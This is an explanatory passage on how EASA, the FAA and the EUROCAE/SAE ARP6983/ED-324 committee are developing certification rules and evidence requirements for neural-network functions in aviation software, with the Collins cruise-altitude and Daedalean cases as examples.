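Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for learned functions. EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal when it described its work to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026.

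EASA sets out its more detailed expectations in a series of concept papers. The latest draft, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations without a human present. EASA says the consultation on the draft closed on 12 August. The guidance centers on "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training. Developers have to control the quality of their data, keep the test data separate, and calculate a limit on how much worse the network might perform on new data than on the data they have.

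For now, EASA excludes learned components at assurance levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It also does not accept a lower level for a network merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. A manufacturer might still argue for a level C network with a level A monitor, an arrangement the industry's guidelines allow for conventional software, but the limits of monitors make that argument hard to support for flight control.

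A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards organization SAE International is writing ARP6983 / ED-324, a standard for developing learned components. It would play the role that DO-178C plays for ordinary software. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, and The Air Current reports that it will be limited to networks trained on labeled examples and then frozen, so that they do not change in service. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting reports to follow in mid-2027.

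The FAA's 2024 roadmap takes a more gradual approach, in which applicants use the existing rules wherever they can, start with low-risk functions, and agree on anything new with the FAA case by case. The agency has criticized the draft standard for emphasizing how developers build a network over how the finished network performs. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics such as the expected error, the confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

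The approaches therefore rely on different mixtures of evidence:

| | Statistical targets | Formal analysis | Process requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | Performance on separate test data, with a bound for new data | Under exploration as a way to comply | Control of data, training and versions |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Performance that the component's requirements specify | No particular role in Bezzecchi and colleagues' account | Most of the document |
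| FAA | Expected error and confidence, set for each system | Could show sensitivity to small input changes | Existing certification rules, with additions case by case |

Paul and colleagues explore an alternative that the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards do not suit. Instead of meeting a list of objectives, the applicant argues that the product has three "overarching properties": its defined behavior is what people need, it behaves that way in all foreseeable conditions, and nothing extra in it is harmful. The argument can combine all three kinds of evidence. But test images cannot establish, at level A, how a network behaves in all foreseeable conditions, and Paul and colleagues conclude that the approach needs more work.

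The clearest regulatory acceptance so far concerns a minor function. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends an economical cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed in writing on what evidence would show compliance, including a description of the conditions in which the network operates, the training data and the test results. This agreement did not approve a product. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected its camera system, which helps pilots of small aircraft spot other traffic, to be approved by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

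In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford concludes from the Collins project that engineers should verify a function by its behavior and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. But the FAA states in *Technical Discipline* that traditional design assurance is not enough for functions that do. Ford's approach works at level D, where a wrong recommendation wastes some fuel and ordinary testing can show that such errors are rare. At level A, regulators accept conventional software largely because people can review its requirements and code, and a neural network gives them much less to review.
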